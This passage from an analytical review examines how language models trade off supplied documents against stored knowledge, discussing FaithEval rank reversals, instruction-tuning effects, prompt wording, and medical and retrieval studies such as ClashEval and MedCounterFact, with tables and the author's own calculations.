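- a false statement about the question, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich"
- a true statement on a related subject, such as one that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris
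- a true but irrelevant statement, such as one about warm water
- a single random word, such as "Calculator"

They call the resulting increase contextual entrainment, a tendency to favour words just because they have appeared in the context. For each kind of context, they fitted a power law:

entrainment = a × (number of parameters)^b

A negative b means the effect shrinks as models grow. For Cerebras-GPT, b was −0.33 for false statements and −0.13 for related ones, but +0.09 for irrelevant statements and +0.22 for random words. By our calculation, a tenfold increase in parameters would reduce entrainment from false statements to a bit less than half and multiply entrainment from random words by about 1.65. Pythia showed the same pattern with somewhat smaller exponents.

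Between the smallest and largest Cerebras-GPT models, the logit boost from a false statement fell from 9.69 to 2.30 points, while the boost from a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. Kukreja and colleagues summarize this as four times more resistance to misinformation and twice the tendency to copy arbitrary words. We calculate the corresponding ratios for Pythia as about 2.4 and 1.7. These ratios don't measure how often the models answer incorrectly.

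The published scores also separate the stored lead from the push of the false statement.

| Model | Stored lead | Push of the false statement | Lead of the true answer afterwards | Boost to a random word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras-GPT 111M | 0.97 | 6.50 | −5.53 | 0.82 |
| Cerebras-GPT 1.3B | 0.83 | 1.11 | −0.27 | 1.28 |
| Cerebras-GPT 13B | 2.10 | 1.07 | 1.03 | 1.97 |
| Pythia 410M | 3.06 | 2.16 | 0.90 | 1.68 |
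| Pythia 12B | 4.90 | 0.77 | 4.14 | 2.78 |

*Average logits. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.*

After a false statement, the smallest Cerebras-GPT model strongly favours the false word on average, while the largest slightly favours the true one. Most of that change comes from the false statement having less effect on the larger model, since the true word's lead from stored knowledge grew by only about one point. In Pythia, both the larger lead and the weaker effect of the false statement contributed. The larger models responded more to random words, so they don't ignore context in general.

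The extra copying is unlikely to produce wrong answers in this test. After a random word in the prompt, the true answer led that word by an average of 5.54 points in the smallest Cerebras-GPT model and 8.24 in the largest. A 13-billion-parameter model boosts "Calculator" more than a small model does, but is still very unlikely to name it as the capital of Germany.

The team reports that the wrong words' logits without context show no consistent trend with model size, but this control fails for false statements. In the team's table, the average for these items rises from 3.65 in the smallest Cerebras-GPT model to 6.19 in the largest, and a power law fits the seven values with an R² of about 0.83 (our calculation). Larger models probably learn that a German city is a sensible completion even when it is wrong. This higher starting point accounts for about a third of the fall from 9.69 to 2.30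 (our calculation). The "four times" figure therefore overstates how much larger models discount the false statement, although the true answer's lead afterwards still improves greatly.

These results also may not carry over to FaithEval. Most of the change in Cerebras-GPT occurs below 3 billion parameters, and every FaithEval model of known size is larger than that. From 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, the boost from a false statement falls only slightly, from 2.46 to 2.30 points. In Pythia it falls more over a similar range, from 2.93 to 2.06. Neither series includes a model close to 70 billion parameters. The models in both series were also trained only to continue text, and the context was one short statement with no instruction to rely on it.

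### Whether larger models check what they read

Samsami, Richter and colleagues (2024) argue in *Too Big to Fool* that larger models resist false information because they compare it with a more robust "world model", the general knowledge stored in their weights. The researchers tested a smaller and a larger instruction-tuned model from each of the Llama-3.1, Gemma-2, Phi-3 and Mistral families on nine multiple-choice datasets, including ARC.

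The researchers' false context was a single line naming a wrong option as correct. For instance, one question asks why magnets stick to a refrigerator door. The correct option is that the door contains iron, but the added line says the correct answer is A, that the door is smooth. The researchers measured the share of its original accuracy that each model lost, so a five-point fall counts as a 6.25% drop for a model that started at 80% and an 8.33% drop for one that started at 60%.

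In all four families, the larger model had the smaller relative drop, averaged over the collections. FaithEval also tested the Llama-3.1 and Phi-3 pairs, though the Phi versions differ in maximum input length. In both experiments, the smaller model in each pair was more likely to follow false information. Samsami and colleagues count this as a failure, whereas FaithEval counts it as correct.

Samsami and colleagues ran two controls that make it unlikely that larger models resist false hints simply by ignoring all hints. When the hint named the correct option, every model's accuracy rose to nearly 100%, so they all used hints on questions they would otherwise have missed. When told to choose a wrong answer on purpose, the larger model complied more in the Llama, Phi and Mistral families, but not in the Gemma family.

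As another control for memorized test questions, the team removed the questions from MMLU and left only the answer options. Nearly all the models still scored well above the 25% expected from guessing. So did a model whose training data was known to exclude MMLU, which means that the options themselves contain clues and that above-chance scores without the question don't prove memorization. This control provides little evidence about whether memorized answers help a model resist false hints. A more direct test would be to give such hints to the Llama model that the team had deliberately trained on MMLU.

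Relative accuracy drop also has a weakness related to the known-answer confound, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. Suppose two models score 60% and 90% on four-option questions, guess at random when they have no stored answer, and follow false hints only on those questions. Both would lose only lucky guesses, but the relative drop would be about 22% for the first model and 4% for the second.

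Even without this problem, the results don't require a model to check a claim against its wider knowledge. The same pattern would appear if a hint changed the answer only when its influence exceeded the stored lead. A true hint would then work when the model has no strong preference between answers, and a false hint would fail when the model strongly prefers another answer. A tester could separate the two explanations by varying how plausible the false answer is while keeping the stored lead the same. A season with 15 episodes instead of 23 contradicts a single fact, while a season with 40,000 contradicts much of what a model has learned about television. If larger models resisted the second claim much more than the first, that would be better evidence of checking.

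### A benchmark where larger models lead on both versions

Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, found no reversal with altered databases instead of altered prose. Their benchmark, ContraTable, uses real data about football players, clubs, countries and transfers. In a second version, they swapped facts such as capitals and stadiums between entries and slightly changed values such as players' heights. They kept the table structure and the records of transfers and games the same.

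The benchmark has 214 matched pairs of questions, with one question in each pair for each database, at three levels of difficulty. In Wang and Liu's examples, the easiest level asks for the capital listed for a country, which takes one lookup. The middle level asks for the capital of a player's country of citizenship, which requires combining two tables. The hardest level might ask whether, on a given date, a player's club was on the same continent as his country of citizenship. The model has to find the latest transfer before the date, then trace both the club and the player to a continent.

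The instruction requires the model to use only the supplied tables and explain its answer briefly. GPT-4o judged the answer and explanation together, so a correct "yes" with wrong reasoning should not count.

| Model | Original, all levels (%) | Altered, all levels (%) | Original, hardest level (%) | Altered, hardest level (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 95.8 | 92.1 | 94.6 | 89.2 |
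| GPT-5.4-Mini | 90.2 | 79.9 | 77.0 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.1 | 72.4 | 66.2 | 55.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 82.2 | 70.1 | 59.5 | 44.6 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 69.6 | 52.3 | 45.9 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 68.2 | 43.5 | 40.5 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 61.2 | 43.5 | 43.2 | 35.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 42.5 | 32.2 | 29.7 | 28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 26.6 | 20.6 | 28.4 | 23.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, not instruction-tuned | 5.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

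Of the 45 pairs of models, 44 keep the same overall order on both databases and one ties on the altered database (our calculation). At the hardest level, Qwen3.5-9B is more accurate than Qwen3.5-2B, scoring 66.2% against 43.2% on the original database and 55.4% against 35.1% on the altered one. Both differences exceed the margin of error, which is about 16 points for the 74 questions at that level (our calculation). The larger Gemma-4 and Llama-3.2 models also do better than the smaller ones on both databases.

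Stored knowledge still interferes. GPT-5.4-Mini's score does not drop on the altered data at the easiest level, but it drops by 10.1 points at the middle level and 18.9 at the hardest. Wang and Liu read the explanations for answers that changed and found that many cited real-world facts instead of the values in the table. The larger models have this problem too, but their better reading and reasoning outweigh it.

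For example, suppose a small model can carry out the required steps on 40% of the questions and, when it does, follows the altered values 95% of the time, for a score of 38%. A larger model carries out the steps on 80% of the questions but follows the altered values only 85% of the time, for a score of 68%. The larger model scores higher despite relying more on stored knowledge. On FaithEval's science questions, finding the planted answer is probably easier for most models, so differences in how they handle the conflict between the passage and stored knowledge have more effect on the ranking.

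Other features of ContraTable may also reduce the advantage of smaller models. Both versions supply tables, so the original task rewards reading as well as knowledge. A model is unlikely to have memorized the answer to a question that combines a transfer date with two countries, so the tables have fewer stored answers to override. The altered values are also individually plausible, since a wrong capital contradicts only one fact, whereas a history of magnetic wood contradicts much of physics.

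The benchmark differs from FaithEval in all of these ways at once, so its results can't show which difference matters most. It also has no closed-book test to measure what each model already knew. None of its models of known size has more than 9 billion parameters, so a reversal between models of 8 and 70 billion parameters could still appear on the same tables.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the only model in both benchmarks. It rose 11 places on FaithEval's counterfactual task, but on ContraTable's middle level its accuracy fell from 78.5% on the original data to 35.4% on the altered data, the largest drop of any model at any level.

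## Tracing the reversal to training, prompts and reasoning

Models of nearly the same size also swap ranks between FaithEval's tests. Mistral-7B beats Gemma-2-9B by 18.1 points on the counterfactual test but trails it by 21.3 on the unanswerable one. Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini both have 3.8 billion parameters, yet their counterfactual scores are 8.9 points apart (our calculation). Size can't explain such gaps, so the developers' training methods and the testers' prompts are likely causes.

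Instruction tuning takes a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and trains it on example requests paired with good responses. Ming and colleagues left base models out of FaithEval because tuned models did much better in early trials. In Wang and Liu's database test, tuning raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the original questions from 5.1% to 68.2%. The accuracy gap between original and altered data also grew, from 4.2 to 24.7 points (our calculation), but the base model answered so few original questions correctly that its gap could not have exceeded 5.1 points. Following one model through tuning shows the effects of tuning more clearly.

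### Reliance on context rises and then falls

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, did this with three base models of about 7 billion parameters (Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B) and three public instruction datasets (TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca). Every 50 training steps, they tested the model on counterfactual contexts. They also tracked its average score on ordinary benchmarks, including ARC-Challenge, the source of FaithEval's science questions.

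One of their counterfactual tests uses biographies of 500 real people with altered details. Another has 400 questions about invented world facts, with the answer at varying positions in the passage. For example, a passage credits Johannes Kepler with the *Iliad*, and the model should answer "Kepler". A further test asks for a phrase that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy", though the familiar ending is "fonder".

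During tuning on TULU, Llama2-7B's reliance on context rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%, while its benchmark average kept rising long after the fall began. On the invented world facts alone, reliance rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. The peak often came well before the model had seen all the training data once. The same rise and fall appeared in all three model families and with all three training collections.

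Goyal and colleagues trace the fall to training examples in which the context repeats facts the model has already stored. Suppose one passage says that Emmy loved playing the violin and another says the same of Einstein, and each comes with a question about the person's instrument. The model needs the passage to answer about Emmy, but it may be able to answer about Einstein from stored knowledge. Training changes a model most where its errors are largest, so the Emmy examples have more influence early on, and the model learns to use the passage. Those errors then shrink, and the Einstein examples gain influence. The model can improve on these by drawing on stored knowledge, and this habit carries over to passages that contradict that knowledge.

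They tested this explanation by removing different examples from the training data:

- Removing the 5% of Alpaca examples that mentioned countries or capitals did not prevent the fall on questions about capitals. New memories of the tested facts are therefore not the main cause.
- Keeping only the 30% or so of Alpaca examples that came with a context did not prevent it either, so a shortage of such examples is not a sufficient explanation.
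- Removing the quarter of examples whose answers the model could best predict without the context almost eliminated the fall. The same filter also worked on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension collection.

The last result is good evidence for the explanation. A smaller training set is unlikely to be the reason, because the context-only filter removed far more data and the fall still occurred. However, the Alpaca filter lowered the model's scores on ordinary benchmarks.

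The team also proved a version of the result for a very simple model with one attention layer. They tracked the share

context share = p(context's answer) ÷ (p(context's answer) + p(stored answer))

where p is the probability that the model gives an answer. Under their assumptions, the share is higher after one training step than at the start, and lower again after the second step. The proof shows that the mechanism can work, but it doesn't establish how much of the fall in a full-sized model comes from it.

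This mechanism could produce a rank reversal between models of the same size. If two developers tuned the same base model for different lengths of time, the model tuned longer would lead on ordinary questions and trail on false passages. Llama2-7B's fall of about 25 points from its peak is almost as large as the 26.3-point gap between Mistral-7B and GPT-4o on FaithEval (our calculation). But the developers of the models tested on FaithEval used their own data and methods, and may have added further kinds of training. To confirm the explanation for FaithEval, researchers would need versions of those models saved at different stages of tuning.

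### Changing the training data

Adding counterfactual examples to the training data only partly helps. When Goyal and colleagues added a set equal to 10% of Alpaca, the model followed altered biographies more often but did no better on the altered sayings. Its accuracy on SQuAD, where the passages are true, fell from 76% to 62%. A model trained this way could score higher on a test like FaithEval's while becoming worse at reading accurate documents.

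Other researchers have also found that the training examples matter. Lee, Yoon and colleagues report in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* that models tuned on examples with a context attend more to the supplied text and depend less on stored knowledge. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* that tuned models became worse at using supplied text when testers applied the chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. An earlier version, *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024), reports that context-dependent examples were rare in all three tuning collections studied. The researchers marked those examples with a special token during training, and adding the token to a prompt later made the model focus more on the context.

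Training for faithfulness can also damage other abilities. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) tuned Vicuna-7B on tasks that depend on a context. The model became more faithful, but its instruction-following score fell by 37.9%. Scores also dropped when only responses of similar length were compared, so shorter responses don't fully explain the fall.

### Methods that make answers more factual

*Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests several methods that aim to reduce a model's false statements without retraining it. TruthX and ITI alter the model's internal signals as it generates text. DoLa compares the predictions of different layers, and ICD compares the model's predictions with those of a version made to hallucinate. The weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat stay the same throughout, which rules out size and amount of stored knowledge as causes of any difference.

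The team measured factual accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They measured context faithfulness by supplying altered facts and asking questions that combined several of them. One prompt includes the altered facts that Stan Lee created the television show *WWE Velocity* and that the official language of the United States is German. The model must then name the official language of the country where the spouse of the show's creator is a citizen. A faithful model follows the altered facts and answers "German".

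| Version of Llama-2-7B-Chat | TruthfulQA (%) | Altered facts (%) | Rank, TruthfulQA | Rank, altered facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With TruthX | 73.9 | 26.5 | 1 | 5 |
| With ICD | 69.1 | 60.5 | 2 | 4 |
| With DoLa | 60.8 | 62.5 | 3 | 3 |
| With ITI | 54.7 | 65.7 | 4 | 2 |
| Unmodified | 54.6 | 82.5 | 5 | 1 |

*TruthfulQA scores use the MC2 measure, the share of probability that the model gives to true answers. Scores on altered facts are for step-by-step answers after ten worked examples. The ranks are our calculation.*

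The two rankings are exact opposites, although the last two TruthfulQA scores are nearly tied. On MC1, a stricter measure from the same test, only seven of the ten pairs reverse (our calculation). TruthX caused the largest drop on altered facts, from 82.5% to 26.5%, a relative decrease of 67.9%. The paper's abstract gives the largest decrease as 69.7%, but its text and table give 67.9%, which matches the published scores.

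The altered-facts questions require several steps, so some of the loss could come from weaker reasoning. Bi and colleagues also tested the models with a procedure that splits each question into single steps and checks each step against the altered facts. With this procedure, the unmodified model scored 54.5% and the modified versions scored between 22.6% and 39.4%, so difficulty combining facts is unlikely to explain the whole loss. Asking the same questions with unaltered facts would show how much the methods damage the model in general.

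### How tuning changes attention heads

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) examines what instruction tuning changes inside models. The layers of a language model contain attention heads. As the model processes a token, each head weights the tokens before it and passes on information from those with the most weight. Earlier research had found that when the context conflicts with stored knowledge, a small number of heads in the later layers largely determine which one the model follows. Context heads favour the answer in the prompt, memory heads favour the stored one, and some heads do both.

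The team compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They presented each false fact in two forms. The terse form was a single sentence, for example that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. The coherent form was a short passage that added supporting details, such as his selection by a professional basketball team. The table shows how often each model version gave the false answer.

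| Model family | Terse, base (%) | Terse, tuned (%) | Coherent, base (%) | Coherent, tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

The tuned models were much less likely to accept a terse false statement, but they still accepted most coherent passages. On terse statements, eight or nine of the ten most influential heads in each base model were also in the tuned model's top ten. Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning reweights existing heads instead of building a new mechanism.

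Suppressing these heads showed that they affect the answer. With five context heads suppressed, the base models gave the false answer less often, by 31 points in Llama, 41 in Qwen and 83 in Gemma. Suppressing five random heads from the later layers made almost no difference on average. The effect was smaller in the tuned models, which gave the false answer less often to begin with because they already rejected most terse statements.

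The terse results may exaggerate how much base models rely on a false claim. Each prompt gives the false sentence and then repeats it up to the last word. A base model, trained only to continue text, may complete the repetition without treating the claim as evidence. The team also used no chat template, so the tuned models did not receive prompts in their usual format.

This study's results differ somewhat from those of Goyal and colleagues, who found that Llama2-7B relied slightly more on context after tuning than before. The tuned models here followed terse statements far less than their base versions did. The models, prompts and training data all differ, so each result could hold in its own setting. Both studies suggest that tuning can make a model rely more on its stored knowledge, at least for some kinds of passage.

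Models almost always accepted the coherent passages in the attention-head study, but FaithEval's 18 models gave the planted answer on only 41.2% to 75.7% of items, even though its passages are long and coherent. One reason may be that the attention-head study's coherent passages repeat the false answer three to five times, while FaithEval's instructions called for only one or a few sentences of evidence among distracting paragraphs. GPT-4 was also much more likely to abandon its stored answer when Li and colleagues repeated the evidence than when they added invented details.

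FaithEval also lists the true answer among the options, which may help the model recall it, whereas the attention-head prompts never mention it. Most of the attention-head prompts are also about which sport an athlete plays, and accepting a different sport contradicts little else that a model learned in training. Given these differences, how tuned models respond to short and long false claims can't explain FaithEval's ranking by itself. A tester could check the effect of length by presenting each FaithEval claim once as a single sentence and once as a passage that repeats it.

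### Instructions that go against training habits

Habits learned in training can also reorder models when there is no false passage. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compares rankings on two tests of instruction-following. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check. Inverse IFEval has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, with instructions that conflict with common training examples. One asks for ten pieces of fitness advice in one paragraph, without a list. Another is an arithmetic question with only wrong options, which the model should point out.

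Of the 15 models compared, Qwen3-235B-Instruct fell from fifth on IFEval to fifteenth on Inverse IFEval, while OpenAI's o3-high and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed near the top on both. Inverse IFEval suggests that tuning on tidy, conventional responses makes models less flexible. This resembles the explanation for FaithEval, where a model also has to override something it learned in training.

However, the two benchmarks share no items, and they differ in language and scoring. A program checks IFEval's answers, while other language models judge those in Inverse IFEval. A fall of ten places could come from any of these differences, and like any other change in rank, it needs an uncertainty interval. Rank also depends on which models are included. In the full results for 22 models, three score below Qwen3-235B-Instruct in both languages (our count). A closer comparison would give each model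 the same request twice, once with a conventional instruction and once with an unusual one.

The Qwen3 results separate size from reasoning better. The "Thinking" versions write out their reasoning before they answer, while the "Instruct" versions answer directly.

| Version (billions of parameters) | Overall, English (%) | Overall, Chinese (%) | Flawed questions, English (%) | Flawed questions, Chinese (%) |
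|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Thinking (235) | 54.2 | 70.6 | 5.9 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3 Instruct (235) | 40.3 | 43.3 | 34.8 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3 Thinking (30) | 49.2 | 61.6 | 11.1 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3 Instruct (30) | 30.4 | 31.4 | 27.0 | 34.1 |

Within each type, Thinking or Instruct, the larger model does better overall, but type matters more than size. The 30-billion Thinking model beats the 235-billion Instruct model by 8.9 points in English and 18.3 in Chinese (our calculation). Differences in training may contribute to this gap. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6, tested with its reasoning switched on and off, did best with it on.

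Thinking did not help with every instruction. On flawed questions, both Thinking models did worse than the Instruct models in both languages, though the exact gaps are uncertain because there were only 45 such questions per language. As in FaithEval, a model that is good at carrying out strange requests can still be bad at noticing that a question has no valid answer.

### How the prompt changes the answer

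Even with the same model and passage, the wording of a prompt can change whether the model answers from the passage or from its stored knowledge. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues tried two ways of making models follow the passage. Their opinion-based prompts present the passage as a narrator's statement and ask for the answer in the narrator's opinion, so the model can repeat a false claim without presenting it as true. They also used counterfactual demonstrations, worked examples where the passage contradicts the facts and the answer follows the passage. Both techniques reduced the use of stored answers in the models of that time.

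The number of worked examples also affects the score. In Bi and colleagues' experiments, unmodified Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 68.5% on altered facts after three examples and 81.3% after ten. A direct instruction may have less effect. Goyal and colleagues told Llama2-7B to answer only from the context, an instruction similar to FaithEval's, and its reliance on context still fell during tuning.

Ming and colleagues also tried a step-by-step prompt on the unanswerable and inconsistent tests, and it improved scores on both across the model families they show. The best score on the unanswerable test was 71.8% with this prompt and 62.1% with direct answers. They don't report results for this prompt on the counterfactual test, so its effect on the main reversal is unknown.

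They prompt the model to give a brief answer first and its reasoning afterwards. A model writes from left to right, so reasoning written after the answer can't change it. Part of the gain could come from FaithEval's lenient scoring, since a model might name a wrong answer, then explain that the true one is unknown, and still earn the point. Asking for the reasoning first and scoring only the final answer would avoid this.

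Reasoning can also bring stored knowledge back into the answer. When Bi and colleagues added step-by-step reasoning to the ten worked examples, the unmodified 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly, from 81.3% to 82.5%, but all four modified versions got worse. On the 13-billion-parameter model, ITI fell from second to fourth of five versions, and DoLa rose from fourth to second (our calculation).

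An instruction that helps with one kind of passage can hurt performance on another. FaithEval's instruction to answer "conflict" when the documents disagree lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on normal passages by five points and GPT-4o's by two, and each model did worse on eight of the ten collections. Ming and colleagues describe this as sycophancy, a tendency to give the answer the user seems to expect. The models may also have mistaken harmless differences within a passage for conflicts. The instruction cut Claude's lead over GPT-4o from five points to two (our calculation), although the passages were the same.

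Whether the instruction is worth its cost depends on how often documents conflict. If q is the share of questions with conflicting documents, the instruction improves overall accuracy when

q × gain on conflicting documents > (1 − q) × loss on normal documents

Claude reported 94.4% of the conflicts when instructed to look for them. If it would otherwise have reported none, the instruction would prevent more errors than it caused when more than about 5% of questions had conflicting documents (our calculation). If it would have reported half as many without the instruction, the threshold would be nearly 10%. Both thresholds assume that all errors are equally serious.

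### Ranking the models again under other settings

A single prompt can't show whether a rank reversal belongs to the models or to the way the tester asked. To find out, a tester can repeat the ranking under several reasonable settings:

1. Choose the prompts before seeing any results. They might include a plain question with the passage, FaithEval's context-only instruction, an opinion-based prompt, and one that allows the model to report a problem with the passage.
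2. Run each prompt with a direct answer and with reasoning before the answer, using each model's normal chat template.
3. Score only the final answer, by the same rule in every setting.
4. Rank the models in each setting, with intervals, and report each model's highest and lowest rank.

Running four prompts under two reasoning settings each gives eight rankings. If a small model beat a larger one on false passages in all eight, the reversal would probably reflect a stable difference between the models. If it did so in only three, the prompt would partly explain the reversal.

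The tester should also compare answers question by question. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found that adding irrelevant text can leave a model's overall accuracy almost unchanged while individual answers flip. Two prompts could likewise produce the same ranking even though the models follow different passages under each. A team choosing a model for one product should give most weight to the ranking under the prompt and reasoning setting that the product will use, and rerun it when either changes.

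## Deciding when following the context is reliable behaviour

Phi-3-mini ranked first on FaithEval's counterfactual test by giving the passage's false answer on about three items in four. Whether that makes it reliable depends on what its users want from the documents and how often the documents are wrong.

### When the document should win

In many uses, the document defines the right answer. Suppose an airline cut its free baggage allowance from 23 kg to 15 kg last month. The airline sets the allowance, so 15 kg is correct, and a model that answers 23 kg from its training data is wrong. A contract likewise determines what the parties agreed. Users can also make a document the standard for a correct answer by telling the model to use only the text, as FaithEval's prompt does.

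Resisting the context is also clearly an error when a question sets a fictional premise. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, ask where the Eiffel Tower would stand if Paris were in Italy. To answer "Italy", a model must accept the premise while still using its stored knowledge that the tower is in Paris. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on yes-or-no questions about causes, such as whether heavy rain promotes cactus growth, given the premise that heavy rain makes deserts expand. The models scored at least 90% when the premise agreed with what they knew, but close to the 50% expected from guessing when it contradicted their knowledge.

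Some systems instruct the model to trust the context over its prior knowledge. The prompt in *Compile, Don't Memorize* (2026) does this for supplied rules and also tells the model to leave out disclaimers such as "in reality". That suits a game's rulebook, but with a faulty medical document, the same prompt would suppress a warning that the reader needs.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) argues that the task determines whether a model should rely on the context or on its own knowledge. In its experiments, though, when a single sentence contradicting a model's own answer came before the question, models followed that sentence at least 95% of the time in nearly every condition, however well they knew the fact.

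### When the source may be wrong

In May 2024, a search engine advised people to add glue to pizza sauce and to eat one rock a day. Pham and Tran point out in *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) that both answers were faithful to the pages the engine had retrieved, a joke in a forum thread and a satirical article. The people asking presumably wanted true advice, even if it contradicted those pages.

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, measured how often models make this mistake. They collected 1,294 questions on drug doses, news, dates, sports records, names and places, each with a document containing the answer. They then altered that answer, changing numbers to between a tenth and ten times the true value and moving years by up to a century. They altered names and places slightly, significantly or comically, so Bob Green could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

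The first two columns of results below cover cases where only the model's closed-book answer was right, and the last covers cases where only the document was right.

| Model | Took the wrong document's answer (%) | Kept its own right answer (%) | Used the right document (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 58.5 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 43.6 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 38.8 | 86.0 |
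| Llama-3-8B | 52.9 | 20.8 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 32.7 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 23.7 | 84.1 |

GPT-4o and Claude Opus used correct documents about equally often, but GPT-4o accepted nearly twice as many wrong ones, so a model can resist wrong documents without becoming worse at using correct ones. The order also differs from that in FaithEval, where Llama-3-8B gave the planted answer more often than GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o. Here it accepted the wrong answer least often of the three, partly because it gave neither answer 26.3% of the time.

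Models accepted small errors more readily than large ones. In a question about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation, the correct answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It adopted the document's figure when that was 30 or 45 mg, but kept to 20 mg when it was 3, 12 or 300 mg. A clinician would probably notice the 300 mg error too, but the model accepted the 45 mg overdose, which is harder to spot.

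Models were also less likely to follow the document when they were more confident in their stored answer. Across the six subjects, each 10-point rise in the probability a model gave its own answer was associated with a drop of 1 to 4.5 points in its preference for the document. Wu and colleagues used this to build a correction that uses the closed-book answer when the model is relatively more confident in it. The correction raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the conflicting cases from 61.5% to 75.4%. The model took the wrong document's answer about 21% of the time instead of 61%, but it also kept a wrong stored answer about 17% of the time instead of 4% (our calculation from the published combined rates).

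GPT-4o answered 46.7% of the questions correctly without a document and 94.1% with a correct one, so these results don't mean that developers should withhold documents. Given how often it kept a right answer when the document was wrong, we calculate that about 60% of the documents would have to be wrong before it did better without them. Wu and colleagues deliberately filled the test with errors, so its rates don't measure how often retrieval systems mislead people in practice.

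### Counterfactual evidence in medicine

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested models in a setting where following the context and resisting it can both do harm. Their dataset, MedCounterFact, starts from 203 questions that compare a treatment with an alternative. Each question comes with reports of randomized trials that are sufficient to answer it. They replaced the treatment throughout with a made-up word, a treatment for something else, an everyday object or a toxic substance, and left the rest of the text unchanged. A report might therefore describe patients receiving a bowling ball or mustard gas. The model had to say whether the outcome was higher, lower, no different or uncertain.

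The nine models often chose "uncertain" for the strange treatments when they had no reports, but with the reports they answered much as they had for the real treatments. Prompting for scepticism raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 points on average for every model. Llama-3.1-405B was about as insensitive as Llama-3.1-8B, so larger models' resistance to one-line false claims did not extend to these trial reports. For toxic substances, the reasoning in up to 80% of responses showed no sign that the model had detected a problem.

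The made-up words are the best argument for following the context. New drugs have unfamiliar names, so a model that accepts trial reports about "blirbex" is behaving as a medical reviewer should. The questions also begin "Given these studies", so they are partly about what the reports show. But for mustard gas, a good response would give the reported result and warn that the treatment is dangerous and the report implausible. The responses rarely included such a warning. Mo and colleagues decline to prescribe one behaviour for all counterfactual contexts, though they think models arguably put too much weight on faithfulness.

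They also tried two remedies on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, adding either an automatic warning about implausible evidence or the model's own closed-book answer. Both made the models slightly more uncertain, but the models still tended to accept the evidence. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) reports similar results on another set of health questions, where GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Haiku agreed with the medical ground truth most often when given helpful documents and least often when given deliberately false ones.

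### Reporting a conflict

A model can also tell the user that the document contradicts what it learned in training. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) measured how often five recent models do this. They used FaithEval items, another conflict benchmark and their own documents on psychology, economics and health, and kept only questions that all five models could reliably answer without a document.

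Only about a third of the responses flagged the conflict, although every prompt contained one. In every model, responses that flagged the conflict were more likely to keep the right answer, but Gemini and Qwen sometimes flagged it and then adopted the document's answer anyway. Gemini and the two open-weight models noted the conflict much more often in their reasoning than in their answers. Many chat products hide the reasoning, so users would not see a warning that appeared only there.

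The models took the passage's answer in most cases on every dataset except FaithEval. Luo and colleagues suggest that FaithEval's overtly false claims are easy to resist. If so, a model that rejects the claim that wood is magnetic may still accept a slightly wrong claim about psychology, the subject where models were most often misled and least often flagged the conflict. FaithEval's counterfactual test doesn't measure whether a model flags the conflict, because a warning doesn't change the score.

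### Trusting a passage only when it deserves it

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, propose situated faithfulness as the goal. A model has it if it answers correctly whether the passage is right or wrong, which requires it to weigh its confidence in its own knowledge against its confidence in the passage. They tested each question with one correct and one incorrect passage and averaged the two accuracies:

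situated faithfulness = (accuracy with right passages + accuracy with wrong passages) ÷ 2

A wrong passage can't supply a missing fact, so the second accuracy can't exceed what the model knows, apart from lucky guesses.

Huang and colleagues compared two prompts. The standard prompt included instructions to use the passage, while the other placed the passage after the question and included a warning that the passage might be wrong. The table shows GPT-4o mini's accuracy with each prompt. RedditQA, their own dataset, uses mistaken posts that people wrote on Reddit.

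| Questions | Standard prompt, right / wrong passage (%) | Warning prompt, right / wrong passage (%) | Share of wrong passages above which the warning helps (our calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedditQA | 96.0 / 12.5 | 91.5 / 79.0 | 6.3% |
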